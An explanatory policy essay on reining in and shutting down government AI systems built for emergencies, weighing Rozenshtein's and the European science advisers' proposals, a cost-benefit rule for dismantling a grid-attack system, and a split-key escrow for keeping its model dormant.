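Rozenshtein proposes that Congress authorise powerful AI systems before the executive uses them, limit emergency declarations to 30 or 60 days unless renewed, and require explanations and human involvement in critical decisions. He would also create an independent inspector general for AI, with technical experts and access to classified systems. He would restore Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which advised it on technical questions, and require companies that sell AI to the government to accept audits.

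Rozenshtein acknowledges obstacles to his remedies. A president can veto limits on his own power, interpret them narrowly or classify the system. Human approval can become a formality, and an inspector general's office may come under the control of the agencies it oversees. Congress and the courts may still defer to the president even if they understand AI well. Rozenshtein says he has more confidence in his diagnosis than in his remedies.

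A limit on declarations would also leave the merged file in place, as the 60-day case shows. His requirement for prior authorisation is more promising, because Congress could give its approval on the condition that the file is deleted and funding ends. It would have to set these conditions before the attack, when it is not under pressure to act quickly.

The European advice gives less attention to shutting systems down after a crisis. None of SAPEA's nine policy options, which include common data standards, training, independent audits and less dependence on foreign suppliers, would require authorities to do so. The closest it comes is a table entry recommending "retention/expiry by default" for data. SAPEA also mentions United Nations guidelines that call for timely deletion of humanitarian data that are no longer needed.

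*Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management* (Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues, 2025) is a statement that the European Commission's chief scientific advisers published alongside the review. According to SAPEA, they want a risk assessment that compares AI tools with the alternatives, and an inventory of tools, particularly those already in use. They also recommend considering what else the money could buy, keeping humans at the centre of decisions and training staff to work with non-AI tools as well, according to a SAPEA summary.

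The inventory may be the most useful of these for ending systems, because a legislature can't close a system it doesn't know exists. Training on non-AI tools matters too, because an agency that can manage without its software has less reason to resist losing it. After cancelling exams because of the pandemic in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to set pupils' grades. Following a public outcry, it dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. It could switch quickly partly because it already had those assessments.

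### What a shutdown costs

If the government dismantles the grid system and another attack comes two years later, people may die while engineers rebuild it. The closure of the famine network shows that this kind of loss can happen, but that network was a permanent forecasting service, so closing it was a different kind of mistake. Systems that monitor rainfall, rivers or harvests without emergency powers should usually keep running. The case for closure is strongest when a system needs emergency powers to get its data.

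For such a system, keeping it available makes sense if

yearly chance of needing it × (rebuilding cost + harm from delay) > yearly upkeep + expected yearly harm from misuse

Suppose the chance of another attack is 5 percent a year, rebuilding the system would cost €20 million, and the delay would cause €100 million of damage. Dismantling the system then has an expected cost of €6 million a year. If upkeep costs €2 million a year, the government should keep the system only if it expects misuse to do less than €4 million of harm a year. Nobody can reliably estimate that harm, and a ministry will tend to put it near zero. Even so, a rare danger alone is a weak argument for keeping the system. If the chance of attack is 1 percent a year, the expected cost of dismantling it falls to €1.2 million, which is less than the upkeep.

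Most of the delay also has little to do with the old data. SAPEA reports field research that found the lack of agreements negotiated in advance was one of the main obstacles to an efficient response. The ministry could therefore keep its agreements with the phone companies, its data formats and its tested software, and practise with made-up household data. Phone locations from the last attack would be almost useless in the next one.

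The model is the difficult part because attacks on a grid are rare, so a model trained on a real one may be hard to replace. A government could reasonably keep only the model, encrypted and dormant, on computers controlled by a body outside the ministry. The key could be split between a court, the audit office and a legislative committee with opposition members, so that any two of them could unlock the model, but only for a new declared emergency and a fixed number of days. The model would run on the outside body's computers so that the ministry could not copy it.

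This arrangement also has drawbacks. Two of the three key holders must be reachable during a blackout, which means keeping parts of the key offline and rehearsing their use. Software that nobody updates may fail when people need it. A dormant system also gives the executive another reason to declare an emergency. The legislature should therefore set an expiry date for the dormant model as well, perhaps after two years. The key holders would then destroy the key unless the legislature voted to keep the model.
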